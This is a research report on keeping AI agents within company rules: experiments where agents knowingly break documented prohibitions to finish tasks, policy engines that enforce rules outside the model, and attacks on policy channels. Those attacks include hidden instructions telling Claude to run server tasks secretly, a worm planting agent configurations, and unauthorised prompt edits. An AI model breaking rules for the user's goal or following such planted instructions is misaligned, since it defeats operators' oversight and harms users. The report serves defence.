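In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample of those violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning 89% of the time. It usually gave the user's goal as its reason for going ahead. Without persistence, six of the models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six did so in 0.5% to 6.2%. A company's choice of model could therefore affect compliance more than anything it writes in the document.

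*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment by the same group, examined the effect of who was supervising. It gave four models three tasks that were impossible within the documented rules. In one, the agent had to bring a record store under a size limit when the only records left to delete were under a legal hold. Adding persistence raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3% overall, and from zero to 27.1% for the one commercial model. For the three open models, a simulated user who regularly asked the agent to justify its last action lowered the rate to 41.7%, while one who expressed trust and told it to carry on left it at 65.3%. When no user was present, an instruction to keep a written record of reasons also lowered the rate, but less than the questioning user did.

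The tasks in these two experiments leave the agent no honest way to finish, so the rates are far above what a company would normally see. The gap between documents and requests is more useful than the rates themselves, and the instruction hierarchy may partly explain it. Lee and colleagues point out that hierarchy training teaches models to put the user's instructions above documents and tool output, which protects them against planted commands. When the document is the company's own safety procedure, the same training works against the company by teaching the model to put the user's instructions above that procedure.

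A rule on an internal web page therefore has little authority, even if every agent reads the page. Moving it into the system prompt should help, because the system prompt outranks the user. The system prompt could also state that a particular document is binding. McCauley and colleagues note that a higher-ranked instruction can give authority to a tool's output in this way, for example to the decision of an authenticated permission checker. Neither of Lee and colleagues' experiments tried this, so how much it would help is unknown. Persistence instructions are often in the system prompt too. An operator who writes both "finish every task" and "never open the customer database" has given the model two conflicting instructions of equal rank, and the hierarchy does not settle which one to follow.

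### What a 91.2% pass rate means over many tasks

Suppose one of the company's agents has a 91.2% chance of respecting a prohibition in each task where one applies. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it stays within the rules in all of ten such tasks is 0.912^10, or about 40%. For 50 tasks, the chance is about 1%.

Failures are probably not independent, because models tend to fail repeatedly at the same things. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed 85.5% of tasks on average over three rounds. If it had had the same independent chance of success on every task in every round, it would have passed about 63% of tasks in all three. It passed 78.2%, because it failed some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. These rates are for whole tasks, not for prohibitions alone. Vasudevan and colleagues saw the same pattern with rules. When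 a model missed a permission in a case, it missed one in at least two of its three runs 68% of the time.

An agent that does similar work all day will therefore tend to follow a rule every time or break it repeatedly. At the extreme, where all ten tasks have the same outcome, the chance of no violations is 91.2% instead of 40%. The expected number of violations is 0.88 per ten tasks in both cases. If each of the 5,000 agents did one such task, the company should expect about 440 violations, however they were distributed.

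When a rule's failures cluster in one type of task, a small trial of that task will probably expose them. But the company's agents all run the same model on the same text, so a badly worded rule would fail in the same circumstances on every machine, and a second agent with the same prompt would be a poor check on the first.

Shen and colleagues give a bound that does not require opportunities to break a rule to be independent. Suppose that at every opportunity, an agent with a clean record so far has at least some fixed probability ε of breaking the rule. Then the chance of at least one violation in *n* opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is only 1%, the chance over 100 opportunities is at least 63%. The bound is useful only if the risk has a minimum above zero, and an agent whose work never brings it near the customer database may have zero risk. Where there is such a minimum, a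 month of good behaviour does not make a violation unlikely over the next year.

### When the text changes in mid-session

The experiments above fix the rule before the agent begins the task and never change it, whereas a policy channel exists to change rules while agents are working. McCauley and colleagues' 84.6% therefore applies to rules that were in place from the start. They explain that they limited their test to a single user request partly because a longer test would have to specify how authorised instructions are updated and what counts as compliance afterwards, which they leave to later work.

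As a guess from the other results, the agent might at first follow the afternoon's ban more reliably than the morning's rules, then less reliably as the session continues. A new rule arrives at the end of the prompt, close to the agent's next action, and GPT-5.5 was much more careful in long conversations when the latest request repeated the rule.

The priority of the new text is less certain. Lee and colleagues had to send their automatic messages as user messages because some models do not accept a system message in the middle of a conversation. A policy update sent the same way would rank no higher than the programmer's own requests, so if the two conflicted, nothing would clearly give the policy priority. A runtime could avoid this by editing the system prompt at the top, since it sends the whole prompt again at every step. But the new rule would then be far from the current task, where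 models are more likely to overlook it. Putting the rule in both places seems sensible, although none of these experiments tested that.

Old text in the prompt can also interfere with a new rule. If the morning's policy allowed the agent to read the customer database, that permission may still be in the prompt when the ban arrives, and the model has to recognise that the ban replaces it. Any customer records the agent read before the ban are also still in its prompt, and a rule against opening the database does not cover what the agent should do with them.

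## What can a rule engine outside the model enforce?

A rule engine can enforce any rule it can check using the information it receives, as long as the agent cannot act without going through the engine. This holds even if the model disobeys its written instructions.

Companies write these rules in a machine-readable language, an approach called policy-as-code, so that software can test, version and enforce them. The main example here is AgentCore, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, for running agents. AWS announced in March 2026 that any customer could use AgentCore's policy feature (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for specifying who may do what.

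### One refund request, step by step

Suppose the model in a shop's customer-service agent requests a call to the refund tool to give a customer $450. A gateway, a server between the agent and its remote tools, intercepts the request and passes the details to the Cedar engine. The engine checks who is making the request, what action it would take, what it would act on, and the call's arguments, in this case $450. The gateway forwards the call to the tool only if the engine allows it.

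AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for a rule engine outside the model by describing the drawbacks of the alternatives. A fixed workflow is predictable but stops the agent from adapting. People who have to approve every action get tired and stop reading the requests. Checks inside each tool are more robust than a prompt but become hard to audit once a company has many tools.

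Cedar has two kinds of rule, permit and forbid. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine denies a request if any forbid rule matches it. The engine allows the request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. If no rule matches, the engine denies the request, which is called default denial.

One of AWS's sample rules permits a refund agent to process refunds of less than $500. Suppose the shop also forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. A $450 refund goes through for an order from last week but not for one from last spring. An $800 refund fails because no rule permits it. The sequence in which the engine reads the rules makes no difference, so no existing permission can override a prohibition that an administrator adds.

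Default denial also keeps agents out of servers that someone forgot to list, such as a backup of the customer database, because the engine permits access only to listed servers. But a forgotten permission stops legitimate work, and AWS warns that an engine with no policies denies everything.

Some facts the engine checks are more reliable than others. In one of AWS's examples, a customer's membership tier comes from a signed login token, which the model can't alter, while the order size comes from the model's own tool call. A rule can limit the amount of a refund, but it can't verify that the customer is owed one.

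Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine that many companies use to control cloud infrastructure, leaves more choices to the policy author than Cedar does. Its language, Rego, can express almost any decision about structured data, and the software that requests a decision has to enforce it. If no rule applies, OPA returns no decision unless the author has written a default, such as denial. The author also has to specify whether prohibitions outrank permissions. This flexibility is useful to a company that wants one engine for many different systems, but it allows a mistake that Cedar's narrower design prevents. If the author forgets the default and the calling software treats a missing decision as permission, the agent can act even though no rule applies.

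Either engine could have flaws of its own. Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* treats Rego and Cedar as custom programming languages with their own execution environments and describes an automated framework for testing their security.

### Two refunds of $400

Plain Cedar evaluates only the current request. A rule that caps refunds at $500 blocks an $800 refund but allows two $400 refunds, because nothing in the second request shows that the first one happened. To catch this, the engine has to be stateful, meaning it keeps a record of earlier actions.

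In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar with this kind of memory. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), a Dogwood rule can check whether something happened within a period, how many times it happened, or what the amounts add up to. AgentCore supports these rules.

The shop could keep its cap on single refunds and add a $500 cap on the total. To calculate the total, it could add the new request either to the refunds that have already completed or to every refund the engine has permitted, whether or not the payment has gone through.

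| Refund requests | Cap on each refund only | Total of completed refunds plus the new one | Total of permitted refunds plus the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| $400, then $400 an hour later | Both pass | Second refused | Second refused |
| Two of $400 at the same moment | Both pass | Both pass | Second refused |
| Two of $400 in separate sessions | Both pass | Both pass | Both pass |

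AWS worked through a case similar to the simultaneous refunds when it released Dogwood. Three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that counts completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed when the engine checks them, while a rule that counts requests blocks the third. InfoQ points out that the two rules differ by a single word. Counting requests is safer because agents often make several tool calls at once, but a permitted refund that later fails in the payment system would still count toward the cap.

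A caller can restart both calculations from zero by opening a new session, because AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session and the calling software chooses the session's identifier. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* says that a similar limit on the number of calls is "not a security control against a determined caller". If the shop needs a firm cap per customer, it should put the cap in the payment system, which processes the refunds from every session.

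Changing the policy also resets the totals. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, adding or updating any history-based rule ends the open sessions that depend on such rules, and each new session starts with an empty history. This stops the engine from judging old events by new rules. But an agent that has already refunded $400 could refund another $400 after an administrator changes an unrelated history-based rule. The longest period a rule can cover is 24 hours, so AgentCore can't enforce a monthly limit this way.

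### Engines that follow data

A stateful engine can also track where information came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, an engine that records messages, tool calls and results in a graph and links each event to the later events it may have influenced. Its rules are written in Datalog, a database query language that can follow chains of these links. One rule blocks an email to an outsider only if the email depends, directly or indirectly, on both an untrusted document and a confidential file.

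Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses planted text to try to divert an agent from its task. With a prompt that repeated the user's request, attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time. Adding FORGE reduced this to 0.9%. But when there was no attack, FORGE also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed by about a quarter, from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter information-flow policy, the agent completed only 33.2%.

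The check took a median of less than one millisecond in the customer-service tests. Most of the delay comes from what the agent does after a refusal. In a small experiment with classified files, runs took 35% to 104% longer with FORGE.

A fixed policy works better for an agent with one job than for a general assistant. An assistant should send money if the user asks it to refund whoever paid them last week, but not if the user asks for a summary of the inbox. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a new policy for each task. The model sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text planted in an email can't influence the rules. For the refund, the policy would make the agent list the week's transactions first, then let it pay only a sender and an amount from that list. If the policy contains only one payment step, the engine also refuses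 a second payment.

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy would allow any version of each attack. Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 62–85% of those in Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. A simple list of permitted tools ruled out about half as many in Toolathlon. This test is harder than FORGE's, which counted attacks that succeeded, so the two sets of figures don't show which engine protects better. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as without it.

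FORGE and Sapien work best when an engine can determine from a tool call what the call will do. A shell command is harder to judge, because it may start a script that opens files and contacts servers. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes an engine from Google DeepMind that runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes its effects, and applies them only if the policy allows. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then repeats the upload with the same command. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the inventory's "sensitive" label moved with the data.

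Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope on two benchmarks and raised false alarms on 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Many of those alarms were reasonable, because in 50 of the 74 cases the agent had tried to edit a protected file that its task didn't mention. A monitor built into Claude Code uses a language model to judge commands. It caught 91.6% of the same attacks and raised false alarms on 9.7% of harmless runs. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy, false alarms fell to 3.5%, but the share of attacks it caught also fell, to 89.2%.

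The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could trace every action, which excludes runs with background processes or database queries. Sistla and colleagues judged that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other needed a person or a model to read the content. For example, if an agent is allowed to edit a program, Tether can't detect whether an edit inserts malicious code. The researchers also refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so it would probably do worse in an unfamiliar environment.

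### Checks that help an agent finish its task

FORGE made agents less useful on AgentDojo, but refusing an action can also keep a task from failing. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied a simulated airline whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's rules forbid. In 78% of the failures by gpt-4o-mini, a small model, the final records were wrong although no tool had reported an error. For example, the agent might have cancelled a ticket against the rules and then told the customer that nothing was wrong.

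Reddy and colleagues added four checks in ordinary code that read the booking before the agent changes it and either allow the change or reject it with a reason. With the checks, gpt-4o-mini completed 42.0% of tasks correctly, up from 29.6%, and a larger second set of runs showed almost the same gain. For the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran each task only five times and did not repeat the experiment. The checks helped because a rejected cancellation leaves the booking intact, so the agent can still find a permitted solution.

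Nearly all of the gain for gpt-4o-mini came from one check, which tested whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. It rejected 161 requests, all correctly. Another of the four checks was right in only 5% of its rejections, but a company that looked only at the overall improvement would have kept it.

The checks added little in a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden changes. Palumbo and colleagues found a similar pattern with three newer models, where FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail ones. An engine therefore helps most when the agent's tools check little and the rules seldom block actions the task needs. AgentDojo met the first condition better than the second, since FORGE's rules also stopped useful work there.

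### Checking a rule change before release

Cedar has no loops and no memory, so software can translate a set of Cedar rules into logical formulas and prove statements about every possible request, not just the ones a tester tries.

AWS gives an example of a change that this analysis would catch. A shop offers bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. Someone edits the exception to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now qualifies for the discount, even though the extra condition looks like a tighter rule. The analysis labels the new version "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds. An administrator could see this before the change reached any agents, and a company that accepts only restrict-only rules from its remote channel could use the same test to reject anything looser.

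The analysis also finds rules that contradict themselves. If an author permits refunds for customers who are gold and platinum members, when they meant gold or platinum, the rule can never permit anything. AgentCore refuses to attach a set of policies when it detects such errors.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, use a similar method on rules that a language model drafts. The model works from tool descriptions, examples of normal tasks and records of past failures. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, then looks for a counterexample:

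∃ r, v : D(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Here *r* is a description of the circumstances, and *v* is a decision to allow or deny. D is true when the circumstances are possible, P is true when the policy gives that decision, and A is a security requirement. The solver checks whether the policy's decision breaks the requirement in any possible situation. If it finds such a situation, the model revises the rules. If it finds none for any requirement, the rules go to administrators for confirmation.

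A clean result covers only the situations that the system's fixed set of records can describe. While the agent is working, a language model fills in some of those records, such as whether an email address came from untrusted text. If the model gets a record wrong, the engine will still apply the proven rule correctly, but it will be working from a false description of the situation.

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) covers rules that change after deployment. When feedback shows that the guardrail made a mistake, a language model proposes a correction. A deterministic checker rejects the correction if any of its rules is malformed or if two rules would give opposite decisions on the same event. The checker also counts the earlier correct decisions that the change would reverse. VEPA weighs these against the mistakes the change would fix, which limits such reversals but doesn't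 rule them out. A new rule takes effect only after enough evidence supports it, and it stops applying if later feedback contradicts it. This would suit gradual improvement, but an administrator who has just learned that agents are reading customer records can't wait for evidence to accumulate.

Adding memory to a policy language can make this kind of proof harder. Cedar's analysis tools don't work on Dogwood's history-based conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Palumbo and colleagues note that checks on FORGE's rules may also be incomplete when the rules follow chains of events. Still, Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of Tether's 24-rule policy for sequences of actions of any length, including that data labelled secret never leaves the local network. A language model helped write the proofs, and Lean, a proof-checking program, verified them. The proofs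 assume that Tether correctly observes what each command does.

None of these methods can determine whether a valid change is wise. If an administrator deliberately raises the refund cap to $50,000, the analysis will show that the new policy is more permissive, but someone still has to decide whether to release it.

### Actions the engine misses or misreads

Every engine described here depends on complete mediation, meaning that each action the policy covers must pass through the check before it takes effect. AgentCore's rules cover only traffic that goes through its gateway. If the refund agent also has a shell and a password for the payment system, it can issue a refund directly, and the $500 cap won't apply. History-based rules also don't control requests between a gateway and agents hosted in a different AWS account or region.

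The most reliable remedy is to keep login credentials away from the agent. FORGE can add them to a web request after approving it, so the agent never needs to hold them. An agent that bypassed FORGE would then reach the payment system but couldn't log in.

An engine can also misclassify an action it checks, especially if the rule matches a command's wording. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule against a download program matches the command as Claude normally writes it but misses other ways of starting the program. For network limits that don't depend on wording, Anthropic recommends restricting which addresses the agent can reach from its sandbox, a closed environment that limits what programs inside it can access.

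AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes another way to avoid matching words. Scripts run in a language that has no direct access to the computer, and a Cedar policy must permit each operation they request, such as reading a file. This is simpler than observing effects as Tether does, but it works only for scripts in that language. Tether can handle ordinary commands, but it slows execution and raises some false alarms.

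The last source of error is translating a human rule into code, because the engine enforces whichever version the author wrote. "Refunds are capped at $500" allows a refund of exactly $500, but AWS's sample rule would refuse it because it permits only refunds of *less than* $500. The sentence also doesn't specify whether the cap applies to each refund, each customer or each day, and the two refunds of $400 pass or fail depending on which is chosen.

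AgentCore lets administrators describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. Software then checks that the rule refers to real tools and that its conditions aren't impossible. These checks wouldn't catch the model writing $5,000 instead of $500, because a $5,000 cap is also a valid rule. Palumbo and colleagues therefore recommend checking both that every requirement in the original has a formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the original. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* and its companion guides, AgentCore can also record a policy's decisions without enforcing them, which gives staff a chance to notice surprising refusals.

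### Checks on the user's machine and at a gateway

Claude Code's permission rules run inside the program on the user's computer, even when the user's company sends them from a central server. Anthropic calls its server-managed settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a computer that the company doesn't manage, a user can get around them without administrator rights. Some sessions never receive them. For example, an automated job that signs in with a separate organisation's key gets that organisation's settings instead.

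These settings still protect a company from a cooperative user's mistakes and from many of the agent's. They are weaker against a user who wants to bypass them or an agent that can change files on the same machine. Similarly, Palumbo and colleagues say that FORGE's guarantee doesn't hold if the policy lets an agent modify the monitor or its rules.

Anthropic recommends device management for stronger enforcement, because the operating system can stop users from editing the settings file. The check still runs on the user's machine, but users need more than ordinary access to remove it. Settings on a laptop don't apply to sessions that run on Anthropic's servers, so a company whose programmers use both local and server sessions also needs the remote channel.

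A gateway runs on a server that neither the user nor the agent controls, so changing a laptop doesn't change the gateway's rules. However, it can check only the calls that pass through it, so it can't block an agent from deleting a file on the laptop. The refund cap therefore belongs at the gateway or in the payment system, and a ban on deleting local files belongs on the laptop. To route customer database access through the gateway, the company could block direct connections from laptops and store the password only on the gateway.

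A gateway also removes the wait for thousands of clients to fetch a new policy. A change there can apply to the next call, whether it is a useful ban or a mistake.

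## What could someone do with control of an agent's policy channel?

Someone who controls an agent's policy channel could stop the agent's work, remove its limits, give it new instructions, send its data elsewhere or run a program on its user's computer. Which of these they could do depends on what changes the channel accepts. An intruder who controls a channel that accepts only bans could at worst halt the company's 5,000 agents. Claude Code's remote channel accepts all five kinds of change.

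The table ranks these changes by how much harm each can usually do alone. The last column follows Anthropic's published list of remote settings that need a user's approval.

| Change | Immediate effect | What else has to happen before serious harm | Does Claude Code ask the user first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on every action | Agents stop working | Nothing, if the work is urgent | No |
| Looser permissions | Agents can do more | An agent makes a mistake or follows planted text | No, unless the change weakens the sandbox |
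| New instruction text | The model reads it | The model complies and has the tools to act | No |
| A new destination for traffic or logs | Data goes to another server | Someone uses the agent | Yes |
| A program to run | The program runs with the user's rights | A routine event, such as the start of a session | Yes |

The two "yes" entries don't hold in sessions that can't show the approval dialog. These include the chat panel of Claude Code's VS Code extension and the Code tab of its desktop app, even though a person may well be at the screen. In a terminal, the user does see the dialog, but refusing closes the program, so an employee with work to do has a strong reason to accept what appears to be a request from their company.

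The order also depends on the job. If agents arrange medical care, a day's stoppage could do more harm than a leaked log.

### A ban that stops work

GitHub accidentally caused a stoppage of this kind on 16 January 2026, when a faulty release made its software treat a missing policy as a ban. Some Copilot Business users lost certain features and models because their companies had never configured the policy. GitHub reversed the release, but the disruption lasted more than ten and a half hours (GitHub, 2026). An intruder could deliberately do the same to all 5,000 agents with one rule.

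Staff would notice a total ban within minutes. An administrator could delete the rule unless the intruder had also locked administrators out of the console. The agents would then resume as their clients fetched the correction. The company would lose working time but no data.

### Looser permissions

Looser permissions are harder to notice because the agents keep working as before. The harm comes later, when an agent does something the old rule would have blocked.

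With written rules alone, the agents at the company in the earlier example committed about 440 violations in 5,000 tasks. A rule engine refuses many of the requests that would cause these violations. If an intruder deletes the engine's rule, those requests go through, and the intruder doesn't need to send the agents any instructions.

Anthropic often requires user approval for a remote settings change in one direction but not the other. For example, a remote setting can turn telemetry off silently, but turning it back on needs approval. Changes to permission rules don't need approval in either direction, so a longer list of permitted actions can reach open sessions within an hour without a dialog. Asking users to approve additions would close this gap, but staff at a company that often adds permissions would soon learn to approve them without reading.

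### New text for the model

In *PolicyHelpers Are a Little Too Helpful*, Barclay (2026), of the security company Origin, tested how far someone could steer Claude Code with text alone. Barclay used a policy helper, a program that Claude Code runs at the start of a session to work out which policy applies to the user, so that companies can give different people different rules. The helper's output can include text that becomes part of the system prompt and takes priority over anything the user writes.

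Barclay's helper added instructions for Claude to collect tasks from a server, carry out the approved ones and say nothing about it. The tasks were harmless, but Claude sometimes refused parts of the scheme, especially carrying out the tasks, and it tried to warn the user that its configuration contained instructions to withhold information. Barclay expects that more plausible wording would reduce the refusals, but doesn't report testing this or give any refusal rates.

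Installing a policy helper requires administrator-level access to the machine, and someone with that access could already run programs without Claude's help. Barclay acknowledges that the demonstration is not particularly valuable to such a person. Anthropic's remote channel doesn't accept policy helpers, but it does accept instruction text, so an intruder in the web console could send text to every agent without first breaking into any of the machines.

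Claude's warnings could help a company discover an intruder who did this. The intruder's text would reach about 830 agents in the first ten minutes, so if each agent had a 1% chance of warning its user, about eight users would see a warning. But every agent runs the same model on the same text, so the real number might be zero or several hundred. Someone would also have to report the warning to the security team.

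Malicious instructions are more dangerous when the agent has powerful tools. Testers at the security company Pentera broke into a victim's email, used it to reach the victim's Claude account, and altered preferences that Claude copies between devices. These changes could make Claude misuse an installed extension that was able to run commands, or persuade the user to install one, and the testers gained control of the machine. The attack required access to the account and affected only one person. But if an agent is allowed to run any command without approval, giving it a new instruction is little different in practice from installing a new program.

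The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 caused harm only through the chatbot's answers. According to xAI's statement, printed in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the change directed the chatbot on X to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget reported that people who asked about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of HBO's streaming service received claims about South Africa. The problem lasted several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

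xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, to add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible or explain how they had got past its review process.

This was the second such incident in about three months. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved edit. xAI probably had no technical barrier to stop staff from skipping its review. If so, the new checks matter more than publishing the prompt, which helps only if the published prompt is the one in use.

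People noticed the May change because the answers were absurd. They might have missed a prompt that made Grok slightly kinder to one politician.

### A new destination for data

An intruder who changes where an agent sends its data doesn't need the model's cooperation. Each request to the model contains the whole prompt, so anyone who receives the requests in readable form can see every file and customer record the agent has read in the conversation. Logs can expose much the same material, because Claude Code can record the full text of its requests and send its logs to an address that the policy sets. If an intruder changed that address, the agents would keep working normally while a copy of their data went elsewhere. A server that replaces the model provider also controls the replies, including any tool calls they request, although the runtime still checks those calls against its permission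 rules.

Anthropic prevents Claude Code from combining a log address from one policy source with login credentials from another, because the combination could send a company's credentials to a stranger's server.

Researchers at the security company Check Point demonstrated that a repository's settings could expose Claude Code users' Anthropic API keys, the credentials that programs use to call the model. The attack didn't require access to an administrator's console, but a developer had to open a malicious repository. In some cases, opening it was enough. An attacker could then use the stolen key to extend the damage from the developer's workstation to cloud workspaces shared with colleagues.

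### A program that runs on the user's machine

A policy that starts a program is the most serious case because the program can do anything the user can do. Coding agents support this through hooks, commands that the runtime starts automatically at set moments, such as the beginning of a session.

*CVE-2026-35603* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) describes a flaw that let one user of a Windows computer set policy for all the others. Claude Code loaded a machine-wide policy file from a directory where any user could write, without checking who had written it. Someone with an ordinary account could therefore supply a policy containing a hook, which would run with the rights of whoever started Claude Code next. If that was an administrator, the person who wrote the policy gained administrator rights. Claude Code showed no dialog, and the attack did not involve the model.

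The researchers, from the security company Cymulate, reported the flaw on 5 January 2026. Anthropic moved the policy file to a protected location and emailed affected business customers beforehand, because the move would break existing set-ups. Version 2.1.75 contains the fix, and Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* confirms that Claude Code no longer reads the old location.

Kalendarov and colleagues found the same weakness in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini command-line tool, and all three were still vulnerable when they published in June. Cursor had not formally replied, OpenAI had not committed to a fix, and Google planned only to update its documentation. In Codex, someone could also use the same file to turn off the sandbox and the approval prompts while planting a program.

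NIST's *CVE-2026-35603 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw in Claude Code, lists a severity of 5.4 out of 10, or medium. The attacker needed an account on a shared Windows machine, and a victim had to start Claude Code afterwards. In MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, CISA recorded no exploitation as of April but rated the technical impact "total". These ratings are compatible because few people are in a position to use such a flaw, but anyone who is can do a great deal with it. An intruder in a company's web console would not need to share a machine with anyone, although terminal users would still see the approval dialog.

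*Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a real attack, the Hades worm of June 2026, which reached its victims through code repositories rather than an administrator's channel. The worm used a stolen GitHub token, a credential that lets software act as the token's owner, to add agent configuration files to every repository the victim could change. When another developer opened one of these repositories in a coding tool, the configuration could start a program that stole that developer's credentials, which the worm used to spread further. The worm also left a program designed to delete the user's files if anyone revoked the stolen token.

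Fogel tracked two accounts that the attackers used to store stolen data. Together, the accounts held roughly 88 encrypted collections of credentials in about 55 repositories. Both accounts went offline during the investigation, so the real total is probably higher.

The Hades worm gives some support for ranking programs above text. It looked for the configuration of 14 AI agents and related systems. In Claude Code it started its program directly, while in Cursor and several others it left instructions for the model to run it. Fogel considers direct execution the reliable method, because Claude Code labels text from a hook and the model may report suspicious text to the user instead of obeying it. Fogel based this judgment on documentation and the worm's code, and did not run the worm or measure how often each method worked.

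Reports differ on how badly an earlier version of the worm, Miasma, affected Microsoft. Fogel writes that it reached 73 of the company's repositories. Kurmi (2026) reports in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* that GitHub disabled 73 repositories after someone used a compromised contributor's account to add malicious files to one of them. The figure therefore counts the repositories GitHub disabled, which may be far more than the worm infected. According to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026), Microsoft said it had restored all the repositories after review and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded affected content.

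A central policy channel would have helped against Hades. Claude Code lets administrators block every hook except the company's own, and Fogel recommends this setting. The company with 5,000 agents could apply the setting to nearly all of them within an hour. Barclay makes a similar case for the remote channel, since a remote policy takes precedence over policy files that an intruder plants on a laptop. Both defences assume the company still controls the channel. An intruder with access to the console could lift the block or add a hook that Claude Code would accept as the company's own.

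### Has anyone taken over a central policy service?

As of early December 2026, no attacker is publicly confirmed to have taken over a remote policy service for AI agents, although attackers have taken over other kinds of management systems. The closest public cases are an insider's change at xAI and two demonstrations by security researchers.

One demonstration involved Lilli, an AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. CodeWall, a company that sells automated security testing, reports in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that its software started with no account or password and gained the ability to read and change Lilli's main database within two hours, on 28 February 2026. The database contained Lilli's system prompts, so an attacker could have rewritten the platform's instructions for the whole firm without releasing new software. CodeWall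 describes its work as verification only and does not report changing a prompt.

McKinsey told The Stack that it fixed the problem within hours. *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* (D'Angelo, 2026) reports the firm's statement that outside investigators found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data. D'Angelo also notes that CodeWall did not publish the exact inputs it used, which makes its claims harder to check. Still, if CodeWall is right about write access, this is the only one of these cases where an outsider with no prior access could have changed the instructions of an entire organisation's AI system.

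The other demonstration was on Google's AI platform. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers needed only a single edit permission to create a rogue agent, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. An attacker would first have to obtain that permission.

The lack of a confirmed attack is only weak evidence that these services are safe. They are new, and a company that suffered a takeover might not notice or disclose it. CodeWall argues that organisations rarely keep a version history of their prompts or monitor them for changes. Anthropic does keep an audit log for its remote channel, which records the account and device behind each change and references to the old and new values. A customer would have to check that log to spot an intruder's edit. Claude Code can also log policy changes on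 the user's own machine, but not those that arrive from Anthropic's server.

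## What has happened when other update and management channels failed?

Attackers have taken over channels much like an agent's policy channel, and honest mistakes have broken others. Software makers use such channels to send out updates, IT departments to manage laptops and phones, and cloud companies to distribute configuration. In the cases below, the channel delivered bad content quickly, and the check that should have caught it came at the wrong point or didn't exist.

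### A genuine signature on a tampered update

SolarWinds sells Orion, software that monitors and manages the computers on an organisation's network. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020) explains that administrators commonly give Orion very broad access, which makes it a valuable target. In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor in Orion's updates, and customers installed it with the updates. The US government later attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

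The tampered updates carried a genuine SolarWinds signature, so a customer who checked it would have found it valid. SolarWinds signs a program at the end of the build, the process that turns source code into a finished product, and the attackers inserted their code before that point. Microsoft found evidence that they had tested this as early as October 2019 by adding empty pieces of code. The backdoor they later inserted had almost 4,000 lines. SolarWinds also concluded that the attackers had injected the backdoor into its builds, and noted that its build process is a common one.

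SolarWinds' official update site offered signed, tampered updates for download between March and May 2020, according to an analysis on the Google Cloud site. On 13 December, about nine months after the first of them, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected products. The backdoor was hard to notice partly because it did little at first, left unpredictable gaps between contacts with its controllers, and stopped running if it detected that someone was analysing it. According to CISA, the attackers took no further action against some of the organisations that had installed it. A customer who tested the update on a few machines for a month would probably have seen nothing wrong.

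Even good logs might not have gone back far enough. CISA advised Orion customers to keep logs for at least 180 days. On the day of CISA's order, 180 days of logs would have gone back only to mid-June, weeks or months after the tampered updates came out.

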